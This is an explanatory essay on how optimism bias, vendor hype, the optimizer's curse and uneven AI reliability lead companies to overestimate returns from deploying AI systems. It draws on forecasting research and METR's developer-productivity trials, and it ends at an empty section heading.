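# Optimism bias and vendor hype in corporate decisions to deploy AI

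## What a deployment decision involves and how overconfidence can be shown

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than occur. Psychologists have found it in students planning a thesis, and researchers who study large projects suspect that it contributes to cost overruns on railways. Many companies now have to decide whether to buy and use an AI system, and optimism bias can affect that decision too. A company can't observe a system's benefits and harms in its own operations before running it there, so it has to rely on forecasts from its managers and the vendor. The vendor's claims may go beyond the evidence, which is called vendor hype whether or not the vendor believes them. If the forecasts are too favourable, a company can follow a careful approval process and still approve a system that loses money or hurts its customers.

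### From pitch to rollout

A hypothetical retailer is considering a customer-service agent, an AI system that answers customers' messages and can carry out simple tasks such as issuing refunds. Its figures are invented, but the steps in its decision are ordinary.

In the pitch, the vendor's sales staff, who earn money if the sale goes through, forecast the share of enquiries that the agent will resolve without a human. The supporting figures are often forecasts too. Sinch, which sells customer-communications software, reports from its own survey that nearly 60% of leaders with an agent already in production estimate efficiency and satisfaction gains of more than 25% within two years. These are estimates by people who had already committed to the technology, but a hurried buyer could mistake them for measured results.

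Asking vendors for more information is of limited help. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of 23 open questions that US state and local governments put to AI vendors. It draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people from both sides of the sale. The governments wanted the forms for due diligence and risk assessment, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checks that answers are complete, not accurate. Vendors fill in these forms voluntarily and often in public, so a private company with a confidentiality agreement may get more informative answers, although the vendor has the same interest in making the sale.

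A sponsor inside the company, here the head of customer service, then writes the business case. Suppose the retailer handles a million enquiries a year at $6 each, the vendor charges $1 for each enquiry the agent resolves, and integration and supervision cost $1.2 million a year. If the agent resolves 50% of enquiries, the retailer saves $1.3 million a year. At 30% it saves only $300,000, and at 20% it loses $200,000. The result depends almost entirely on the resolution rate, which the sponsor probably took from the vendor's pitch. Approval brings the sponsor a budget and some standing, usually long before anyone knows the true rate.

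A pilot then replaces some of the guesswork with measurement. The project team runs the agent on some of the enquiries for a few weeks and reports what happened. But the company still has to forecast how the agent will handle the other enquiries over a whole year. If the team picked simple enquiries for the pilot, or the vendor's engineers stood by to fix problems, a forecast based on the pilot's results will be too optimistic, even if every figure in the pilot report is correct.

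Different people review the risks. According to *How to Win Buy-In for Agentic AI Investments Across the Enterprise*, in the trade publication CX Today, legal, compliance and security teams increasingly play central roles in evaluating customer-service agents before launch. They estimate the chance of harm, such as the agent leaking personal data or promising a refund that the company does not owe. They gain little from approving an agent and may be blamed for an incident, so they have an incentive to be cautious, unless the chief executive has already announced the launch. But in the public sector, according to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations can add AI features to existing systems without triggering a review. A company that pays for software by subscription could acquire AI in the same way.

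An executive or an investment committee then decides, usually from a summary that lists the benefits the sponsor claims beside the risks the reviewers identified. These decision-makers gain if the company gains, but they may also want to be seen to act on AI. During rollout, the operations managers make the last forecasts, which cover the launch date and how many staff they can move to other work. By then the company has signed the contract, and few people have any interest in revisiting the earlier forecasts.

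### Two kinds of deployment risk

Deployment risk is the chance that an AI system in use will miss its business case or cause harm. The retailer's agent could resolve half of all enquiries, as the sponsor forecast, and still give some customers false information about their legal rights. It could also harm nobody but lose money because customers keep asking for a person. A company can therefore be right about one of these risks and badly wrong about the other, so a good record on savings is not evidence of good judgement about harm.

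Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who compares the plans of large projects with their results, found that business cases are typically poor predictors of a project's actual value. In *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2012), he said the same of the social and environmental impact assessments that accompany them. His evidence comes from major projects, many of them public infrastructure, so it gives no error rate for forecasts about AI.

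Forecasts of harm are also much harder to check, because serious incidents are rare, while every deployment has a resolution rate. Suppose a risk team puts each deployment's chance of a serious incident at 1% a year and the true chance is 5%. Twenty such deployments would have about a 36% chance of getting through the year without one, so the team could understate the risk fivefold and still have a clean record.

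### Three errors of judgement

People use "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had mixed them up too, and that the mistakes do not always occur together.

A company shows optimism bias when its central forecasts are repeatedly too high, for example if it expects its agents to resolve 50% of enquiries and they average 35%, with similar shortfalls in project after project. Overprecision means setting too narrow a range around the forecast. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the rate will fall between 45% and 55% should be wrong about one time in ten. If outcomes fall outside such ranges half the time, the forecaster is overprecise. They are not optimistic if the misses are as often above the range as below it, but they may still approve a project that they would have rejected with a wider range.

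Overprecision is more consistent than overestimation. Moore and Healy report that when experimenters ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer to a factual question, the ranges contain it less than half the time. People tend to overestimate their own performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, so it isn't safe to assume that forecasts of AI projects are optimistic without checking.

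The planning fallacy is narrower than either. It means underestimating a project's time, cost and risk despite knowing that similar projects overran. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, and traced the error to the information planners use. A planner can look at the details of the current case, which they called singular information, or at how similar cases turned out, which they called distributional information. People rely on the details of the current case, even when those are scarce and results from similar cases are available.

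They use arithmetic to explain why this makes plans too hopeful. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large, and people are bad at combining such chances by intuition. Similarly, if the retailer's launch in six months depends on seven independent things going right, each with a 90% chance, it has only a 48% chance of happening on time. A manager who considers the seven one by one will see little reason to worry, because each is likely to go right.

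In later work, Kahneman called the two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. The inside view builds a forecast from the details of one's own plan. The outside view starts from a base rate drawn from the results of a reference class, a set of comparable past projects. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attributed overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors forecasts to plans and scenarios.

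They illustrated it with a story about one of Kahneman's own planning failures, which the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces. In 1976 he was helping to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone on the team to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He added that this team was, if anything, slightly below average. Nobody disputed the figures or acted on them, and the team finished about eight years later. The expert had known how similar groups fared when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it fell within the team's range.

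The story is a good one, but it is weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman agreed, and when he retold it for McKinsey Quarterly he said the outside view's accuracy in this case was surely a fluke. He argued for the outside view on the general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

Choosing comparable projects is difficult for AI because, as Flyvbjerg notes, they are hard to find when a technology is new and unfamiliar. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial remedy for new products, whose costs differ too much to compare directly. Planners can ask by what percentage such projects usually exceed their budgets, since the causes of unrealistic planning are much the same everywhere. The retailer may find no past projects like its agent, but it can still look up how far its last ten software projects fell short of their promised savings.

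### Forecast against outcome

Showing that a company's forecasts are biased requires many forecasts recorded in advance, each paired with a measured outcome. Without a record, people may misremember what they expected, and if the sponsor only estimates the outcome, the comparison is between two forecasts.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would submit, and the course coordinator recorded the actual dates. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, and fewer than a third met their own estimate. Even when the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, fewer than half finished by the date they gave. Students who predicted longer times still tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so a biased forecast can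 help to rank projects, but it should be adjusted before it goes into a budget.

The averages leave out four students who had not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later, so the true gap was wider. A company that compares forecasts with results only for the AI systems it kept will also understate the gap, because the ones it abandoned were probably the worst.

A single failed project doesn't show that a company was overconfident. *Delusions of Success* (Lovallo and Kahneman, 2003) contrasts overoptimism with the standard economic explanation, in which companies take sensible gambles and some of them fail. Both explanations predict failures, so distinguishing between them requires results from many projects. If forecasts are unbiased midpoints of the possible outcomes, each project is as likely to beat its forecast as to miss it, and fifteen or more misses in twenty independent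 projects would occur only about 2% of the time. Twenty deployments of one vendor's model are closer to a single project if they all suffer when the vendor changes it.

Few managers ever see twenty outcomes, which may be why the errors persist. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside them more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, as their ranges missed about as often as their stated confidence implied. They make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and learn the answer within a day. A manager who forecasts one AI deployment and moves to another job before the savings are due doesn't get that chance to learn.

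### Rival explanations for a gap

Even a long run of disappointing results can have causes other than bias, such as benefits that arrive late. If the retailer measures its savings after six months, while staff are still checking every answer the agent gives, it may find none, then find plenty a year later. The remedy is to put a date in the forecast and measure on that date. If a sponsor promised savings within six months and they took eighteen, the forecast was too optimistic about timing.

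The technology may also change between the forecast and the measurement. If the vendor replaces the underlying model after the pilot, the team is comparing a forecast about one product with a result from another. A better model can make a forecast that was too high look accurate, and a model that behaves differently from the one the team tested can make a sound forecast look wrong. It helps to record the model version and keep a fixed set of test enquiries to run on both models.

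A forecast can also be wrong because the forecaster deliberately overstated benefits or understated risks to win approval or a sale, which is called strategic misrepresentation. It produces the same gap between forecast and outcome as optimism bias, but the forecaster never expected the forecast to come true. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who had asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

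Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 about how much of the gap is deliberate. Flyvbjerg held that honest experts would have learned from such a long record of consistent overruns, so the forecasts must have been deliberately distorted. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that experts learn so reliably, and the contrast with weather forecasters supports them. The thesis students were also far too hopeful, with no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but students do not compete for funds. By Flyvbjerg's account, he and Kahneman came to agree that both causes operate and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and the pressure rise. On that view, errors in forecasts for a small software subscription will come mostly from honest optimism, while those for a chief executive's flagship AI programme will come from a good deal of both. This is an extrapolation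 from railways and other large projects, though a reasonable one.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training in judgement might help a sponsor who wants an accurate forecast, but it can't help one who already has an accurate forecast and has chosen to report a different one. Flyvbjerg proposes changing the incentives by rewarding accurate forecasts, penalising inaccurate ones and having outsiders check them. He expects better methods alone to fail because people can game any method. To help identify the cause, a company can also ask people who gain nothing from approval to forecast the same resolution rate, privately and before they see the business case. If their forecasts are as high as the sponsor's and the agent still falls short, deceit is unlikely to be the main reason.

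## Formal models of why chosen AI systems disappoint

An AI system can fall short of its forecast even if every forecaster was honest and unbiased. A company that tests several products and buys the one with the best score tends to buy one that got lucky in testing, and the luck doesn't carry over into use. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. A model from 2026 shows how a product can do well on benchmarks and still fail on much of the work people give it, and another from the same year shows why a sensible company might start an AI project that it will probably abandon.

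### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company is choosing among several products. Each has a true value, which the company would learn if it could test the product forever, and an estimated value from a limited test. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that if a product's test were repeated many times, the results would average out to its true value. The company buys the product with the highest estimate.

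Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the company should expect disappointment. Call the product it buys the winner, and the one with the highest true value the best. They may be the same product, but the company can't tell. With V for an estimate and μ for a true value,

V(winner) − μ(winner) ≥ V(winner) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

No product has a higher estimate than the winner or a higher true value than the best product, so the winner is overestimated by at least as much as the best product is. Luck in the tests doesn't affect which product is truly best, so the best product's estimate is right on average. The winner's overestimate must therefore average zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever luck can change which product wins.

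The size of the effect depends on how many products there are and how much they differ. If they are all equally good, and the test errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the test error with two products, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Equally good products are the worst case, because luck alone decides the winner. A product that is much better than the others will usually win on merit, which reduces the expected disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. When three products' true values are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22, which a later correction attributed to a simulation error (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

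Suppose the retailer from the previous section tests five customer-service agents, drawn from a market where accuracy on its enquiries averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between products. Each test score has an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is roughly what a test on 64 enquiries would give. The variances of true accuracy and error add up (25 + 25 = 50), so the scores have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. The highest of five scores averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 88.2%. Half of the variance in scores comes from luck, so on average only half of the winner's 8.2 points above the mean are real, and its true accuracy averages about 84.1%.

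| Products tested | Enquiries per test | Error (standard deviation, points) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 5 | 84.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 64 | 5 | 88.2% | 84.1% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 5 | 90.9% | 85.4% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 256 | 2.5 | 86.5% | 85.2% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 93.0% | 82.6% | 10.4 |

These figures are rounded and assume normal distributions, which is a rough approximation for a test with 16 enquiries. Adding vendors widens the gap but also improves the product the retailer chooses. Noisier tests widen the gap and make the choice worse.

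The retailer was right to buy the winner. A product picked at random would have averaged 80%, and even a perfect test would only have found one averaging 85.8%. The statistician Andrew Gelman likewise argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that such decisions aren't bad, but that a naive estimate of what they will deliver is too optimistic. The harm comes when the retailer puts 88.2% in its business case and plans staffing around it.

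Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by benchmark score, have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that among models with the same average performance, scores near the top of a ranking tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. It estimates that one score was 0.9 percentage points too high and lowers it to 78.3%. That error is much smaller than the retailer's 4.1 points, probably because large benchmarks contain far more than 64 questions. Keeping the questions private stops vendors from training on them but doesn't reduce this inflation, which comes from sampling noise.

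A company with only one vendor can have the same problem if it approves the product only when the pilot result clears a hurdle. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses such a case for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score well, and the analysis also applies to a pilot. On the retailer's figures, its agent breaks even if it resolves 24% of enquiries. Suppose the true rate is 22%, which would lose $100,000 a year, and the pilot's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The pilot will clear the hurdle about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will overstate the rate by about 3 points on average. The retailer will then expect to save about $50,000 a year from an agent that loses $100,000. An investment committee that ranks twenty AI proposals by forecast savings and funds the top three is also selecting on noisy estimates, even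 if the company has never compared vendors.

The older winner's curse is that the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01, and groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some profit. If the retailer puts its contract out to tender, the vendors face this curse, because the lowest bidder has probably underestimated its own costs. The retailer could still suffer if that vendor later cuts support or raises its price at renewal.

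### Correcting the winning score

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the company knew before the test. For the retailer, this means keeping only a fraction of each product's distance from the average. This fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is the variance of the true accuracies divided by the variance of the scores. Here it is 25 / (25 + 25), or one half, so the corrected forecast for the winner is 80 + 0.5 × 8.2 = 84.1%. If the retailer has the right average and spread, its corrected forecasts will be right on average, even for winners.

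*SAGE* (2026), a study of automatic improvements to AI prompts, explains that a precise measurement keeps nearly all of its value, while a noisy one moves most of the way back to the average. This can change the decision when some tests are more precise than others. An agent that scored 88% on 64 enquiries shrinks to 84%, while one that scored 86% on 256 enquiries shrinks only to 84.8%, so the retailer should buy the second. If all the tests are equally precise, shrinking the scores changes the forecast but not the ranking.

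The average and the spread are hard to know. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about the correction, objected that the adjusted figures are still estimates and that it isn't obvious where the starting assumptions should come from. The retailer can estimate the true spread by subtracting the variance of the test errors from the variance of the scores, but with five products this estimate will be unreliable. That doesn't make raw scores safer, since using them amounts to assuming that the test had no error.

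Shrinkage works best for a company with many past results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a version of it on experiments at Meta, and it reduced bias more than existing methods did. A buyer comparing five vendors has much less data. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction also depends on whether the company wants an accurate estimate of the winner's value or a choice with little regret.

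Shrinkage can't fix an error that all the scores share. If the test enquiries are easier than real ones, all five scores will be too high, and so will the average that the retailer shrinks them towards. Shared errors make the optimizer's curse milder, because an error that raises every score equally can't change which product wins. If the agents are built on the same underlying model or tested on the same enquiries, the curse may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, but the chosen agent may still perform worse than its score.

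### Uneven reliability

Longer tests shrink the optimizer's curse, but they don't help if the test contains the wrong mix of tasks. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). "Jagged" means that AI can do one task very well and fail at another that looks similar.

He introduces the idea with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so they experience an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can accept an average of up to 6 metres, the bridge seems safe enough by the engineer's average of 5 metres but not by the average the walker experiences. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

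In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. The correct answers follow a random path (a Brownian motion), so the AI's expected error is zero at these points and largest midway between two neighboring ones. Averaged over a gap, the expected squared error is one sixth of the gap's length. The AI is worth using on a task if its expected squared error there is below the user's tolerance, which is lower when mistakes are more serious. Users can't see where the AI has the correct answer, so they must rely on it for every task or for none.

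The benchmark in the model weights every gap equally, but users' tasks are spread evenly along the line and so land more often in long gaps. The average gap that users meet is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 and the mean is 5, so CV is 0.6 and the average gap that users meet is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8.

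This produces a range of cases in which a company adopts a product that it shouldn't. Let R be the error that the company can tolerate divided by the average error on the benchmark. A company that trusts the benchmark adopts the product if R is at least 1, but its workers benefit on average only if R is at least 1 + CV². Between these two values, the company adopts the product and its workers are worse off for relying on it. With gaps like the bridge's, this range is from 1 to 1.36. If the known points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and the average error in use is twice the error on the benchmark, so the range is from 1 to 2. If the AI learns more but its knowledge stays just as uneven, the range doesn't change, although a particular product may improve enough for its R to rise above the range.

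Gans does not fit the model to data. Real tasks don't lie along a line, as the model assumes, but he shows that large gaps also get more than their share of tasks in higher dimensions, though the exact factor may differ. The result depends much more on the assumption that AI is weakest in the areas where users have the most tasks, which could easily be false for the retailer. Suppose its agent resolves 60% of questions about deliveries and 20% of complaints about faulty goods. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would resolve 40%. If 70% of real enquiries are complaints, it will resolve only 32%, but if 70% are about deliveries, it will resolve 48%, which is better than the test result.

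In both cases, Gans recommends weighting the score for each type of task by how often the organisation meets it, which its usage records can show. If those records don't exist, he suggests reporting how much the scores vary between types of task, as a warning that the average may mislead. The retailer probably has years of past enquiries to count, so it can make this correction before buying anything.

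Gans's model also predicts too little adoption. An AI that is unreliable on average can still be useful to someone who knows which tasks it handles well. In his baseline case, if relying on a product blindly gains nothing on average, his formula implies that a user who could see the expected error on each task would still get about a third of the value of an error-free system. A company that can't see where the product is reliable might reject it and lose that value.

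Learning from experience doesn't always solve this. If workers use the AI only for tasks they believe are safe, they get no feedback on the rest and may never discover that a new version has become good at them. Gans calls this an abstention trap. It requires that workers learn little about distant tasks from experience with one task, and that nobody experiments deliberately. A company can thus adopt a product too early because of its benchmark results, and its workers can later avoid using it for tasks where it has become reliable.

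### Acting early for what it teaches

Companies can also have good reasons to start AI projects with poor prospects. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) treats adoption as a real option, a chance to invest later that a company can decline if conditions turn out badly. In the model, a company can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Deploying earns savings at once, but the company can't recover its set-up cost, and its system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. If it pilots or waits, it sees how much AI has improved before deciding whether to deploy. The pilot costs money and earns nothing directly, but it makes the company better at using AI, for example by teaching staff how to prepare data and check outputs.

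A pilot is better than waiting exactly when it costs less than the discounted value its lessons are expected to add to that later decision. Suppose the retailer's pilot costs $100,000, and its lessons raise the chance that an agent available next year will be worth deploying from zero to 25%. If deploying that agent would bring a net gain of $600,000, the lessons are worth $150,000, ignoring the delay, and the pilot is a good investment even though three in four such pilots lead to no deployment. A pilot that produces an impressive demonstration but teaches nothing that will still apply to next year's products isn't worth any cost.

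A company should delay full commitment when piloting or waiting is worth more than deploying now. Tewari illustrates this with invented values, in arbitrary units, for a company considering AI with a current quality of 1. The last column follows from his formula.

| Expected later quality | Deploy now, capturing 20% of the improvement | Pilot | Wait | Share of improvement needed to justify deploying now |
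|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 73% |

Faster expected progress raises the value of all three choices, but it raises the pilot's value most, so it strengthens the case for delaying full deployment unless the company can replace the underlying model cheaply. Greater uncertainty about progress, with the same average, also makes piloting and waiting more valuable, because the company can decline to deploy if progress is poor. It doesn't change the value of deploying now. Large savings available today favour deploying early, as does a risk of losing customers to faster competitors.

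Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI and discloses that he may hold investments affected by these themes. His model's logic is standard, but it doesn't show that companies learn enough from real pilots to justify the cost. He assumes the company knows in advance how much it will learn. A sponsor with a weak business case could also use "learning" to defend almost any pilot. The model leaves out harm to customers, which could make an early deployment much worse than its financial return suggests.

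### Telling these mechanisms from psychological bias

Under the optimizer's curse, if the retailer tests all five agents again on fresh enquiries, the winner's score should fall from about 88.2% to 84.1%, the lowest score should rise from about 71.8% to 75.9%, and the average should stay near 80%. If instead each agent's sponsor had forecast its accuracy too optimistically, the forecasts for the losers would be too high as well. Few companies collect this evidence, because they rarely measure the products they rejected.

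Cases where nobody made a selection can sometimes show whether forecasts are too high for reasons other than selection. Suppose head office installs the same agent in all fifty of its regional call centres and each manager forecasts the savings. If the forecasts are too high on average, selection among the call centres can't be the reason. The managers would have to make their own forecasts, though, since copying the score that won the vendor its contract would reintroduce the optimizer's curse.

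To check whether uneven reliability explains the shortfall, the retailer can take the agent's test results for each type of enquiry and weight them by how often each type actually arrived. If this gives the rate that the agent achieved in use, the forecast was wrong because of the mix of tasks. If the agent did worse in use than in the test on every type, the mix can't explain the shortfall, and the test may have been too easy or the vendor may have helped the agent during the test.

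The chance of full deployment that a company wrote down at the start of its pilots helps show whether it was too optimistic. A company that gave its pilots a 25% chance and fully deployed a quarter of them was well calibrated, even if its record looks wasteful from outside. It would have been too optimistic if it had given them a 70% chance and had the same record, regardless of what it learned from the pilots.

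These explanations can also combine. Suppose ten sponsors propose agents that would each resolve 35% of enquiries. The sponsors overestimate this by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A committee that funds the highest forecast will expect about 44.7% and be disappointed by almost 10 points. Most of that gap comes from choosing the highest of ten forecasts, and the committee could have allowed for it without knowing anything about the sponsors' psychology.

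## Experiments that compare forecasts with measured results

Forecasts can be too high just because someone picked the highest ones. Researchers can rule this out by collecting a forecast for every task and then randomly choosing which tasks get AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, did this with software developers in 2025. The developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The tools they used are now out of date, and METR had trouble repeating the trial with newer ones because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

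### Developers' forecasts of time saved

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

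The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table shows everyone's answers, scaled to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (confidence interval 102 to 139) |

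The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. The experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although they had read a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at AI companies, which have products to sell. But the economists, mostly academics and PhD students, were just as inaccurate, and the developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the errors look more like honest optimism than strategic misrepresentation.

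The developers knew which tasks would take a long time. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Similarly, the thesis students in the first section ranked themselves fairly well and still finished late. But the developers misjudged the difference between working with AI and working without it, which is what a business case for AI depends on.

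After the study, the developers still wrongly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. The trial itself relied on developers to report their hours, but reporting hours worked is much easier than estimating how many hours the other way would have taken. A company that ends a pilot by asking staff how much time they saved is asking for the harder estimate, and staff who were slowed by about a fifth could report saving that much.

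Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up, and it was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. These reasons are tentative, because the trial was too small to test them separately. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster.

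The trial had 16 developers using one generation of tools, so it is closer to one test of a shared belief than to 246 independent tests. The error could easily have gone the other way on different work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which developers hired online all wrote the same simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The confidence interval for the measured gain ran from 21% to 89%, so they may not have underestimated it. Still, the two trials' results fit the contrast that Moore and Healy found between hard and easy tasks.

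Self-reports can also fail to identify which users save time. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 doctors using AI that drafts notes from their conversations with patients. About 87% thought they were spending less time on documentation, and heavier use of the tool was associated with modest time savings. But the doctors who thought they had saved time were no more likely to have done so than the others, so a hospital could not have used their answers to decide who should keep the tool.

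### The trial repeated with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The second trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task with little supervision.

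The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger because some developers and tasks were missing from the data.

More developers than before turned the study down because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take two hours either way, all ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show no saving.

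That example exaggerates the problem, since METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. The argument also assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. They were wrong about the average effect in the first trial, but they may still be able to rank tasks correctly. The developer in the example also might never have spent 20 hours on those tasks without AI. If the tasks were worth only three hours of work, AI has made them worth doing but has not saved the company 36 hours.

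There were other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR bases its view that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 on conversations with participants as well as measured times, and it calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change. An improvement is plausible, since the first group of developers went from 19% slower with AI to an estimated 18% faster, and the most obvious biases would have made the improvement look smaller than it was. But only ten of the 16 developers in that group returned, and they may differ from the six who didn't.

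A forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong in the spring of 2025 but may have been about right, or even too low, less than a year later. The tools improved, so the forecast could become accurate without any improvement in the developers' judgement. If a company rejected AI coding tools because of the first trial, it would have needed to test them again within months. A company that bought them in early 2025 expecting to save 24% could have ended up satisfied, even though it had no good grounds for its forecast.

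Self-reports have not become easier to trust as AI tools have improved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast (a 67% time saving). When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise much more than value because people can use AI to do many more tasks that were hardly worth doing before.

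Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents are probably not typical.

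The respondents also forecast that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with their later impressions, but the two could agree even if both are inflated.

In November 2026 METR tried a design that did not require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), all participants had the same job, making a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, because METR chose the task. The result is useful to a company deciding whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with using no AI.

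METR also studied a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which concerns the pace at which Anthropic improves its models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis) and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This makes it harder to believe that AI still slows skilled developers down in general, but METR did not test anyone's forecast, and few buyers of AI resemble Anthropic.

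A forecast of productivity needs to specify how productivity will be measured. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. With so many indicators available, a sponsor who promises "higher productivity" without naming one can probably find one that improved.

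### Executives forecasting a share price

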